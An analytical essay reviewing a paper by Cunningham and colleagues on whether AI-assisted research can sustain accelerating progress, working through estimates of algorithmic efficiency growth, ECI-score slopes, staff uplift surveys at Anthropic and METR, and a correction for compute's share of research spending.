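The paper estimates growth in research effort by averaging the growth rates of the inputs, weighting each by its share of research spending. It uses spending shares because a laboratory that got more research from a dollar of chips than from a dollar of salaries would move money into chips until the last dollar spent on each bought the same amount of research. At that point, an input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort to that input. Staff at the leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, and the total supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. The paper uses a factor of three for both,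 so research effort also triples each year regardless of the weights. The return is therefore ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, where the natural logarithm, ln, turns a yearly multiple into a continuous growth rate.

An elasticity compares percentage changes, but a one percent rise in the ECI score has no particular meaning because Epoch AI chose the scale for convenience, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Cunningham and colleagues therefore define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI score. With this definition, m is the proportional rise in research effort per ECI point, and k is the number of ECI points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). The choice of scale doesn't affect the loop strength, because doubling the number of points between any two models would double k and halve m.

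To estimate k, the paper uses training compute as a stand-in for efficiency. It assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, the product of efficiency and training compute. Across the models in Epoch's data, a regression of ECI scores on the logarithm of training compute has a slope of about 6.5. Doubling either efficiency or training compute therefore adds about 4.5 points, and a tenfold increase in either adds 15.

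With r at 1 and k at 6.5, the condition becomes m > 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Strictly, a rise of 0.154 in the logarithm of effort is a rise of nearly 17 percent in effort, but the difference from 15 percent is small next to the uncertainty in the inputs. Because r is 1, every doubling of efficiency has to double research effort to reach the threshold. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points, and 4.5 increases of just under 17 percent compound to a factor of two.

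The requirement applies to all research effort, including the compute for experiments. A model that only helped engineers write code 15 percent faster would not meet it.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the threshold with Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released six weeks apart in April and May 2026. The paper puts the two models one point apart, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive. The gap has since widened to three points, with scores of 157 in Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* and 160 in Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8*, which would raise the required gain to more than 50 percent.

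According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI fits the scores of all models and the difficulty of all benchmarks together, so new results for one model can shift the scores of others. The uncertainty in a score is also often larger than one point. For example, the 90 percent interval for OpenAI's o1-mini runs from about 133 to 138. The threshold per point therefore makes more sense as an average over many models than as a test of one new release.

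### How fast efficiency grows

The yearly tripling comes from a 2024 Epoch study, which is old for this field. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The study covered only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and came out before the first reasoning models. It also assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

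Several later estimates are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) gave a central estimate of sixfold a year. They measured how capability rises with compute within families of models that share the same training data and algorithms, such as the different sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2. They then attributed to better algorithms whatever improvement at the frontier compute couldn't explain. This gave fourfold to twentyfold a year, depending on the family. When they estimated the effect of compute from all models together, efficiency grew only 2.7- or 3.5-fold a year.

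In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho reviews the evidence and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold, though he says his guess could easily change. He lists a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker as threefold, with an interval from twofold to fortyfold, while Cunningham and colleagues report it as 3.5-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate.

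These figures differ partly because Ho's tenfold figure includes post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training. According to one estimate in his review, the early reasoning models alone brought a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics benchmarks. But public data on post-training compute are too scarce for anyone to estimate a trend reliably.

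MIRI's figure concerns catching up to an existing level of capability, and follows the models that did so with the least compute so far. Developers can catch up with little compute through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3 percent of its training compute. Estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency, even though it may do little to help a laboratory train the best model in the world.

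Small samples also make estimates unreliable. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair gives a gain in training efficiency of more than 200 million-fold a year. Comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b gives a more moderate estimate. The latter is a much later OpenAI model that used the same amount of training compute but scores far higher on a broad knowledge test. Ho reports that this pair implies growth of two- to fivefold a year. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed about fourfold in 2025, in a remark quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

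In principle, a figure that includes post-training is better for the threshold, since ECI scores reflect post-training. But Ho also thinks that much of the measured progress comes from better data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions. The paper's measure of research effort includes researchers and compute but not spending on data. If some of the efficiency gain came from bought data, r is too high and the threshold too low, because the ratio treats that gain as the result of researchers and compute.

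### The threshold with other inputs

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the threshold only for a yearly tripling. The table applies their formula to other growth rates, keeping the slope at 6.5 and assuming that research effort still triples every year. The last two columns show how fast ECI scores would rise at each rate, with training compute constant and with it growing fivefold a year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | r | Threshold per ECI point | ECI points a year, constant training compute | ECI points a year, fivefold growth in training compute |
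|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 6 | 16 |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% | 7 | 18 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13.5% | 8 | 19 |
| 6-fold | 1.63 | 9% | 12 | 22 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% | 15 | 25 |

The paper estimates that each ECI point has recently added about 9 percent to research productivity. That would be roughly enough to sustain an acceleration at sixfold growth and more than enough at tenfold growth, so the choice of one input could reverse the paper's conclusion. In their note with METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft.

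The tenfold figure is hard to reconcile with the other numbers, though. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with tenfold annual growth in efficiency and a slope of 6.5, this implies a gain of about 25 ECI points a year, but Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by only 14 points a year since September 2024. Even with the paper's own figure of threefold growth in efficiency, the implied gain is 18 points a year. At least one of the inputs is probably too high.

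The slope is a likely source of error, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, and a regression across all models attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute. Ho and colleagues make this point about their own data, where the slope is 0.22 across all models and 0.168 within families, on the scale they use before converting to ECI. Reducing the slope of 6.5 in the same proportion gives about 5, which raises the threshold from 15 to 20 percent.

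That correction is incomplete, because a lower slope also changes the estimate of r. If compute explains less of the rise in capability, algorithms must explain more, so efficiency must have grown faster. The two errors cancel when the same slope serves both purposes. Multiplying the slope by the growth rate of efficiency gives the number of ECI points that better algorithms add each year, and the condition reduces to

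m > growth rate of research effort / ECI points a year from better algorithms

With the paper's inputs, this is 1.10 / 7.1, or 0.15 again. Ho and colleagues provide a separate check, since they estimate that algorithms alone add about 0.3 units a year on their scale. GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ECI and 0.68 or 0.84 units above it on their scale, depending on which of two versions of Sonnet is used. So 0.3 units is about 7 to 9 ECI points, and the threshold is about 13 to 16 percent. This supports the paper's figure as a central estimate, but Ho and colleagues' range of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year would put the threshold anywhere from 7 to 46 percent.

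The main uncertainty is therefore how much of the observed rise of 14 points a year came from algorithms. If training compute grew fivefold a year and the slope is 5, compute accounts for about 8 points and algorithms for 6, which makes the threshold about 18 percent. If training compute hardly grew, algorithms account for nearly all 14 points, and the threshold is about 8 percent. Ho wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which suggests a threshold closer to 8 percent. Such slow growth in compute would also make his tenfold estimate compatible with a slope of 6.5. Data on the training compute of recent models, which laboratories rarely disclose, would probably do more to settle the threshold than another historical estimate of r.

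### Which way the assumptions push

The ratio of growth rates equals r only when efficiency grows at a constant rate. If efficiency growth is speeding up, effort is rising by more than is needed to sustain the current pace, so the ratio understates r and the true threshold is below 15 percent. If efficiency growth is slowing down, the true threshold is higher. Reasoning models may have sped up progress, so 15 percent seems more likely to be too high than too low for recent years.

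Research effort may also have grown faster or slower than threefold a year. If staff only doubled each year and accounted for a third of research spending, effort would grow about 2.6-fold a year and the threshold would fall to 13.5 percent. A third is roughly the share of salaries in one estimate of the cost of training models.

Counting inference compute would instead raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out because the inference share of spending is probably still low and their efficiency figure dates from 2024. The effect depends on how large the share became. If inference went from 0.1 to 10 percent of research spending while other inputs kept tripling yearly, it would have added about 10 percent to research effort over those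 six months, compared with 73 percent from the other inputs. With efficiency still tripling every year, the ratio would fall to 0.85 and the threshold would rise to about 18 percent. Some of that rise might be temporary, because new effort takes time to produce better algorithms.

Combining all the inputs into one quantity also lets the paper apply a return from the era of human research to research by AI, on the assumption that both run into diminishing returns in the same way. If AI systems run out of easy improvements and get stuck sooner than people do, their return is lower and the threshold is higher. If they can find improvements that people would miss, their return is higher and the threshold is lower.

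Using effective compute assumes that better algorithms help equally at every training scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) instead found larger gains at larger scales. If training compute is fixed, new algorithms might therefore add fewer than 6.5 points per unit of log efficiency, which would raise the threshold.

The slope might also change as models improve. Cunningham and colleagues treat it as constant because ECI scores have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of compute over many orders of magnitude. If the slope decreased, each gain in efficiency would add less capability and the threshold would rise. The full condition for acceleration in capability therefore has a fourth term for changes in the slope, which Cunningham and colleagues assume is about zero.

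The baseline model also omits a way for AI to increase research without becoming more capable. Better inference algorithms let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can improve both training and inference. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues show that this effect adds to the strength of the core loop. The total could exceed one even if the core loop were too weak by itself, so including the effect would lower the threshold.

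*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a related distinction. In its model, capability sets how much research would be possible with unlimited effective compute, and effective compute supplies the automated labour to approach that limit. Research capacity stays bounded if only one of the two improves.

Cunningham and colleagues think the inference loop is currently weak. They cite a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer. If other research tasks follow the same pattern, running more copies of current agents would lower the threshold very little.

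## How the 9 percent figure is derived

Whether AI progress meets the 15 percent threshold depends on how much each ECI point adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on this, because studies of uplift don't relate it to a measure of model capability. They therefore make a rough estimate from one staff survey and the ECI scores of two models.

### From fourfold uplift to a rate per point

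The estimate starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies from that time didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive, so the paper assumes no uplift at that point. Claude Opus 4.8 stands 16 ECI points higher in the paper's data, and by the time it came out Anthropic's staff had reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If the gain built up evenly, each point multiplied their productivity by the sixteenth root of four:

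4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

This is the 9 percent. Its logarithm is 0.087, which can stand in for m, the rise in research effort per point. With r at 1 and k at 6.5, the loop strength is

1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

At this strength, better AI makes up for a little over half of the slowdown that comes from ideas getting harder to find. Progress would still slow down if laboratories stopped adding staff and compute. With the same growth in these outside inputs, efficiency would grow about 2.3 times as fast in the long run as it would without the feedback (1/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3).

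Cunningham and colleagues call the fourfold uplift "very likely to be an overestimate". They use it to show that even a high value falls short, so 9 percent is a generous reading of the evidence, not a measurement. It is also generous because it treats a gain on the staff's own tasks as a gain in all research effort, including compute for experiments.

The choice of start and end points probably raises the figure further. Staff reported the fourfold uplift for Claude Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8, and Anthropic (2026) concluded in the Opus 4.8 system card that Opus 4.8 wasn't an advance on Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview is two points above Opus 4.8, the gain is spread over 18 points and the rate falls to 8 percent. The survey also compared Mythos Preview with no AI, so any help staff got from Claude 3.7 Sonnet is counted in the later gain. If that help was worth a factor of 1.3,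 the rate over 16 points is about 7 percent.

### What the fourfold figure measures

The survey appears in the system card for Mythos Preview, the technical report Anthropic published in April 2026 when it gave selected partners access to the model. Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them, compared with having no AI assistance. The answers varied widely and had a geometric mean of about 4x. METR (2026) describes the survey as a Slack poll of 130 people.

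Anthropic published almost nothing else about how it ran the poll. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt notes that "4x" could mean several very different things. It could mean that the staff's current tasks would take four times as long without AI. A much stronger meaning is that AI helps as much as if everyone at the company worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt calls this second measure serial labour acceleration. He guesses, with low confidence, that it was about 1.55, and he thinks well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4.

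The paper measures the growth of human research effort by the growth in staff, so the calculation should ideally use the number of extra people without AI who would be as useful as the AI. Neither meaning quite matches this. Greenblatt thinks adding staff is much less useful than speeding everyone up by the same proportion. A serial acceleration of 1.55 might therefore be worth more than a 55 percent increase in staff, in which case using 1.55 would somewhat understate the gain.

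Anthropic estimated that a fourfold uplift in productivity had raised the overall pace of progress by a factor of less than two, because research also needs compute to test promising ideas at scale. It wrote that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times as much uplift, or about 40-fold. If the relationship has a constant elasticity, fourfold uplift raises the pace by about 30 percent. Greenblatt is very sceptical of this conversion, at least if uplift means serial acceleration, and thinks about fivefold uplift would be enough to double the pace.

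Other evidence in the system card suggests that the model was less useful for research than the poll implies. In a separate survey of 18 people, only one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Staff also made several early claims that the model had produced a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed up and found that either the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or the model had carried out a plan that a human had specified.

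### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR ran a more careful survey of 349 technical workers, including 129 academics or doctoral students, 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. METR asked how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. One question was how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would need to hire to replace them. The median reported speed gain was threefold, while the three measures of value had medians between 1.4 and 2.

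The answers differ because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI doesn't help with anything else. The week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI, which is almost the fourfold uplift in Anthropic's poll. But the researcher wouldn't have spent three weeks on the website, and it may add very little to the research. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff answered by estimating how long their present tasks would take without AI.

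Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual views on AI. Seven respondents claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two measures of value. METR found public output from only two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported lower gains than any other group, possibly because they knew that developers in an earlier METR experiment had badly misjudged their own productivity.

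### Two trials

That experiment was a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers in early 2025. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

The trial shows that people can misjudge even the direction of the effect, but it tested early-2025 tools and is now mainly of historical interest. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18 percent for the original developers and 4 percent for the new ones. Both intervals included zero, running from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase for the original group and from a 15 percent reduction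 to a 9 percent increase for the new one.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline. As AI gets more useful, this kind of trial loses more of the people and tasks that benefit most, so the survey and the trial are biased in opposite directions.

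Records of actual work avoid some of these problems, but they don't show what would have happened without AI. METR (2026) analysed coding-agent transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026 and estimated that AI had cut the time for the assisted tasks by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats these factors as a soft upper bound on the true uplift, because people choose agents for the work that agents do fastest.

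### Merged code

The amount of code engineers add to a company's software is easier to count. Favaro and Clark reported that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) works out what this implies about research output. He gives his own view, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In the simplest model, research output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code times the square root of everything else. Eight times as much code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

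Kwa's estimates stay between about 2.75 and 3.1 across a range of assumptions about how well code substitutes for other research work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers spend less of their time coding once coding gets easy. To produce eight times as much code, they then need AI to make each hour of coding more than 20 times as productive, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a fourfold gain per hour is enough for the same eightfold rise.

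The quality of the code matters more. In the early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.8 times as wordy, the true increase is 4.4-fold, and a version of the model that separates routine from important code gives an uplift of about 2. Researchers may also write things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that diagrams a project's tasks, or write more code because it has become fun. Kwa's central estimate, which allows for these problems, is about 2.5.

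### How the result changes with the uplift

The paper calculates a rate only for fourfold uplift. The table applies the same calculation to other uplift values, still assuming no uplift at the start and a 16-point gap.

| Evidence | Uplift | Gain per ECI point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, lowest median for value | 1.4 | 2% | 0.14 |
| Greenblatt's guess | 1.55 | 3% | 0.18 |
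| METR's survey, highest median for value | 2 | 4% | 0.28 |
| Kwa's estimate from merged code | 2.5 | 6% | 0.37 |
| Anthropic's poll | 4 | 9% | 0.56 |
| Uplift needed to reach the threshold | 11.7 | 17% | 1.00 |

The threshold appears as 17 percent because the column shows ordinary increases, not logarithms. For the average return over these 16 points to reach the threshold, the uplift would have to be almost three times what Anthropic's staff reported. Survey errors are unlikely to have hidden an average return above the threshold, because that gap is large and most of the known biases make the reported uplift too high.

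Other biases lower the estimate, however. Questions about individual productivity don't capture research that AI agents do by themselves or gains from reorganising a company around AI. Both were probably small when Anthropic ran its poll, but they could become important as agents take on more of the work.

### Average and current returns

A bigger problem is that 9 percent is an average over more than a year of progress, while acceleration depends on how much the next point adds. If uplift was negligible for the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight, the recent rate would be 0.173 per point in logarithms, or about 17 percent on the scale where the threshold is 15 (19 percent as an ordinary increase). The loop strength would then be 1.13, which is above one, even though the total gain and the average would be the same.

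Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising. They argue that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Slightly improving a model that can hardly do any useful research doesn't speed research up much, but improving one that writes most of a laboratory's code affects a lot of work.

Anthropic's data fit this pattern, though it is hard to tell how steep the rise is. In a 2025 survey, Anthropic employees reported a 50 percent productivity boost. If that survey and the later poll measured the same thing, about 70 percent of the fourfold gain, measured in logarithms, came after the first survey. Merged code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

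Kwa's simplest model takes the square root, so the rise from 2.5 to 8 becomes an increase in uplift from about 1.6 to 2.8 over half a year. At Epoch AI's general trend of 14 ECI points a year, that is roughly 9 percent per point. The same method gives about 7 percent per point over the full 16 points. On this evidence, the return has risen but is still well below the threshold. If Anthropic's models improved faster than the general trend during that half-year, the recent rate per point was lower.

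Respondents to METR's survey expected uplift to grow more slowly. They recalled an uplift in value of 1.3 in March 2025, reported 2 for March 2026 and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. At 14 points a year, uplift grows by about 3 percent per point in the first year and under 2 percent in the second. These forecasts are weak evidence, but they illustrate how uplift could keep growing while the return per point falls.

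Later polls at Anthropic point the other way. In October 2026, staff put their uplift at about 12 on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Research effort would have to double within 4.5 ECI points to reach the threshold, so these answers, taken literally, could put the loop close to or above one. But METR reviewed the polls and considered them very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff had put little effort into their answers, and that a gain for individuals doesn't mean the whole company speeds up as much.

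### A check from spending

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate m, without asking anyone about productivity. As with the other inputs, inference compute's share of research spending serves as the elasticity of research effort to the number of AI researchers. To get m, they multiply this share by the percentage increase in AI researchers that would be worth as much as one ECI point. Older estimates of the trade-off between training and inference imply that this increase is roughly 15 to 30 percent.

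At those values, a return of 9 percent a point would require inference to be 29 to 58 percent of research spending. Reaching the threshold would require a share of at least half. The paper gives no data on the actual share but describes it as probably still low. If it were 10 percent, each point would add only 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort, close to the lowest rows of the table.

The trade-off behind this estimate comes from a 2023 study that predates coding agents, and it combines results from different tasks and generations of models. The estimate would also understate AI's contribution if a laboratory spent too little on inference because it hadn't yet worked out how much was worth buying. Still, the method suggests why the return could rise quickly. If the value of a point stays the same, m grows in proportion to the inference share, and the 100-fold rise at OpenAI shows how fast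 that share can change.

### Measurements that would replace the estimate

The most direct replacement would be a randomised trial in which a laboratory gave its newest model to randomly chosen teams while others kept an older one. METR's trials compared AI with no AI, but m depends on the difference between a better model and a worse one. Such a trial is on the paper's list of data that companies could collect and publish.

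The models would have to be fairly far apart. With a gap of one point, the trial would need to distinguish a 9 percent gain from a 17 percent gain, but the intervals in METR's second trial were at least 24 percentage points wide, even with over 800 tasks. With a gap of eight points, a 9 percent return would double productivity and a return at the threshold would multiply it by 3.4, a difference that would be much easier to detect. Engineers might also be more willing to work with an older model than with no AI. However, the trial would need to measure the value of the research, or it would repeat the problem with the website.

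The paper also recommends that companies publish how they divide research spending among staff, experimental compute, inference and data. They should also report what share of technical advances comes from research that AI does by itself, and how well agents do on real training problems. Ideally, companies would compare what they get for the same money from agents, from people and from both working together.

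Better surveys would be cheaper. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about the value of employees' work, since they may judge it more accurately than the employees do. It also suggests asking people what payment they would accept to give up AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them, so that respondents have a reason to answer carefully.

Companies already have some of these data but have commercial reasons to keep them private. Anthropic opened its internal records to METR for a study in late 2026, but it redacted from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

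## What changes when compute's share of research is counted

In the 9 percent figure, a gain in staff productivity is counted as a gain in all research effort. But if AI helps a researcher write the code for an experiment in one hour instead of four, running the experiment still takes as many chips for as long as before. Laboratories spend much of their research money on such runs, so a staff that gets four times as much done doesn't produce four times as much research.

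Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this. They note that better AI tends to raise research output by less than it raises productivity on human tasks, because labour is only part of research, but they don't put a number on the difference. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, likewise argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, as well as on its productivity at those tasks and on bottlenecks. (He is not the Charles Jones of the Jones law.)

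The missing number is labour's elasticity, α, which is the percentage by which research effort rises when researchers get one percent more done and experimental compute stays the same. If α were one, the 9 percent figure would need no correction.

### From spending to elasticities

Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million a year on researchers and $200 million on experimental compute. One percent more researchers would cost $1 million, and one percent more compute would cost $2 million. If the laboratory has divided its budget well, the last dollar spent on either input adds the same amount of research effort, so the extra compute must add twice as much as the extra researchers. If doubling both inputs doubles research effort, the elasticities of research effort with respect to the two inputs add up to one. Labour's elasticity is then one third and compute's is two thirds, the same as their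 shares of spending.

The general proof follows the same steps. Let L be the amount of labour and w its price, and let X be the amount of experimental compute and p its price. An extra dollar buys 1/w units of labour, which raise effort E by (∂E/∂L)/w, or 1/p units of compute, which raise it by (∂E/∂X)/p. If these gains differed, the laboratory could get more research for the same money by moving some of its budget. At minimum cost they are equal, so call their common value v. Then

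elasticity to labour = (∂E/∂L) · L/E = v · wL/E

elasticity to compute = (∂E/∂X) · X/E = v · pX/E

The elasticities have the same ratio as the amounts spent, wL and pX. If we assume constant returns to scale, they add up to one, so each equals its input's share of spending. This assumption is harmless because research effort is an index without natural units. If doubling the inputs less than doubles progress, the exponent λ in the Jones law accounts for the loss.

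The argument fails if the laboratory can't buy as much as it wants at the going price. If chips are scarce and an extra chip is worth 1.5 times its price, compute's elasticity in the example above would be 0.75 and labour's 0.25. Competition for staff can have the opposite effect. If hiring one more person means raising everyone's pay, a laboratory stops hiring while an extra researcher is still worth more than their salary. If that researcher were worth 1.5 times their salary, labour's elasticity would be about 0.43.

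A laboratory may also misjudge what its inputs are worth. In that case, Cunningham and colleagues treat the shares as evidence of what the laboratory believes. Those beliefs can be out of date, especially if it ordered its chips before coding agents became useful.

The equality also holds only for small changes, and a fourfold uplift is not small. The simplest way to extend it is to assume that the elasticities stay constant:

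E = (uL)^α · X^(1−α)

Here u is the uplift. If researchers can't easily make up for a lack of experiments, α falls as uplift rises, and the formula's answer is too high. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily one input replaces the other. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

Laboratories could estimate α without assuming that they minimise cost. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. If α is one third, doubling only the researchers would raise effort by 26 percent, and doubling only the compute would raise it by 59 percent. Randomly assigning amounts of labour and compute to teams would give better evidence but would be expensive, though using AI labour instead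 of human labour would make it cheaper.

### How laboratories divide their budgets

For labour's share, Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ben Cottier and co-authors at Epoch AI, who estimated that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Their estimate is useful as history, but it predates the widespread use of coding agents and doesn't cover a laboratory's whole research budget.

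Later estimates concern how compute is divided between experiments and final training runs. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90 percent to experiments, meaning training that didn't directly produce a released model. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu found similar proportions at Chinese companies, as did Jacob Morrison and co-authors for the OLMo 3 family of language models. Laboratories therefore probably use much more compute for experiments than for finished models. But a laboratory could use 90 percent of its compute for experiments and still spend more on salaries than on chips, so these figures don't determine α.

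Labour's share may have fallen since Cottier's study, because OpenAI's spending on compute has grown faster than its staff. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates both growth rates. At those rates, labour's share would fall from a third to a fifth in about a year and a half if pay per person stayed constant, and more slowly if pay rose.

One third and one fifth are therefore reasonable values to try, though neither is a measurement for 2026.

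### The 9 percent figure with compute included

If α is one third, a fourfold uplift multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Spread over the same 16 ECI points, this is a gain of about 3 percent per point instead of 9. The loop strength is

1 × (0.087/3) × 6.5 ≈ 0.19

With a labour share of one fifth, the gain per point is about 1.7 percent and the loop strength is 0.11.

| Labour's share of research spending | Research effort after fourfold uplift | Gain per ECI point | Loop strength | Increase needed to reach one |
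|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (no correction) | 4.0 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| One half | 2.0 times | 4.4% | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| One third | 1.6 times | 3% | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| One fifth | 1.3 times | 1.7% | 0.11 | 8.9 times |

The threshold of 15 percent stays where it was, because it already refers to all research effort and doesn't depend on labour's share.

Counting compute's share of research lowers the feedback loop's strength from 0.56 to between about 0.11 and 0.19, where 1 is needed to sustain acceleration. At the uncorrected strength, efficiency would grow 2.3 times as fast in the long run as it would without feedback. With the correction, it would grow only 1.13 to 1.23 times as fast.

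Better measurement of uplift is unlikely to close a gap of this size. Without the correction for compute's share, the staff would have reached the threshold by becoming about 12 times as productive over the 16 ECI points. With a labour share of one third, they would have had to become about 1,600 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a doubling of uplift in October 2026. Taken literally, that would raise research effort by 26 percent, which would meet the threshold only if the doubling came within 1.5 ECI points.

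The correction also makes the paper's conclusion less sensitive to its other inputs. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, r is 2.1 and the uncorrected loop strength is about 1.2, but correcting for a labour share of one third lowers it to 0.39. If the entire fourfold gain came in the last eight ECI points, the same correction lowers the recent loop strength from 1.13 to 0.38.

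Anthropic's conversion of uplift into progress, in which 40-fold uplift doubles the pace, points to a similar α. It implies an elasticity of pace to uplift of about 0.19. Pace rises with research effort to the power λ, so this elasticity equals λ times α, and a λ of 0.6 gives an α of about 0.31. Greenblatt's alternative, in which fivefold uplift doubles the pace, implies an elasticity of 0.43. With a labour share of one third, that would require a λ greater than one, but his figure refers to serial acceleration, not extra staff.

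Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, estimated in a September 2026 essay that, on the best current data, the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He added that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same. His estimate is similar to the range of 5 to 9, but it is not necessarily independent support for the compute correction. His follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, attributes the weakness of the loop to diminishing returns at every step of improving AI. Diminishing returns could lower r, or the capability gained from better algorithms, even if research needed no experimental compute.

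### What happens to r

Compute's share also matters in the simplest model, in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. There, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, and progress accelerates if r exceeds one. But if experiments need compute of their own, which also stays fixed, only one of the two inputs doubles. Research effort is then proportional to A^α, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(αλ−β). Progress accelerates only if

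α · r > 1

If r is 1 and labour's share is one third, the loop strength is 0.33 even when AI does all the research. Acceleration would require r above 3, or above 5 if labour's share were one fifth.

Few historical estimates of r are that high, but one can't simply multiply them all by α. Many of them count only researchers, which introduces a bias of its own. Suppose that researchers grow at a rate g_L and experimental compute at a rate g_X. On a steady path, efficiency then grows at the rate r · [α · g_L + (1−α) · g_X]. An economist who counts only researchers divides this by g_L and gets

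r · [α + (1−α) · g_X/g_L]

If both inputs grow at the same rate, the bracket equals one and the estimate is correct. If compute grows faster, the estimate is too high, because some of the progress attributed to researchers came from running more experiments.

Ho and Whitfill's data on OpenAI show how large the bias can be. Counting only staff gives an r of 1.32, compared with 0.96 when compute has two thirds of the weight. With compute held constant, the return to labour is a third of 0.96, or 0.32. Someone who put 1.32 into the simplest model would expect acceleration, but the loop strength would be 0.32, about a quarter of that.

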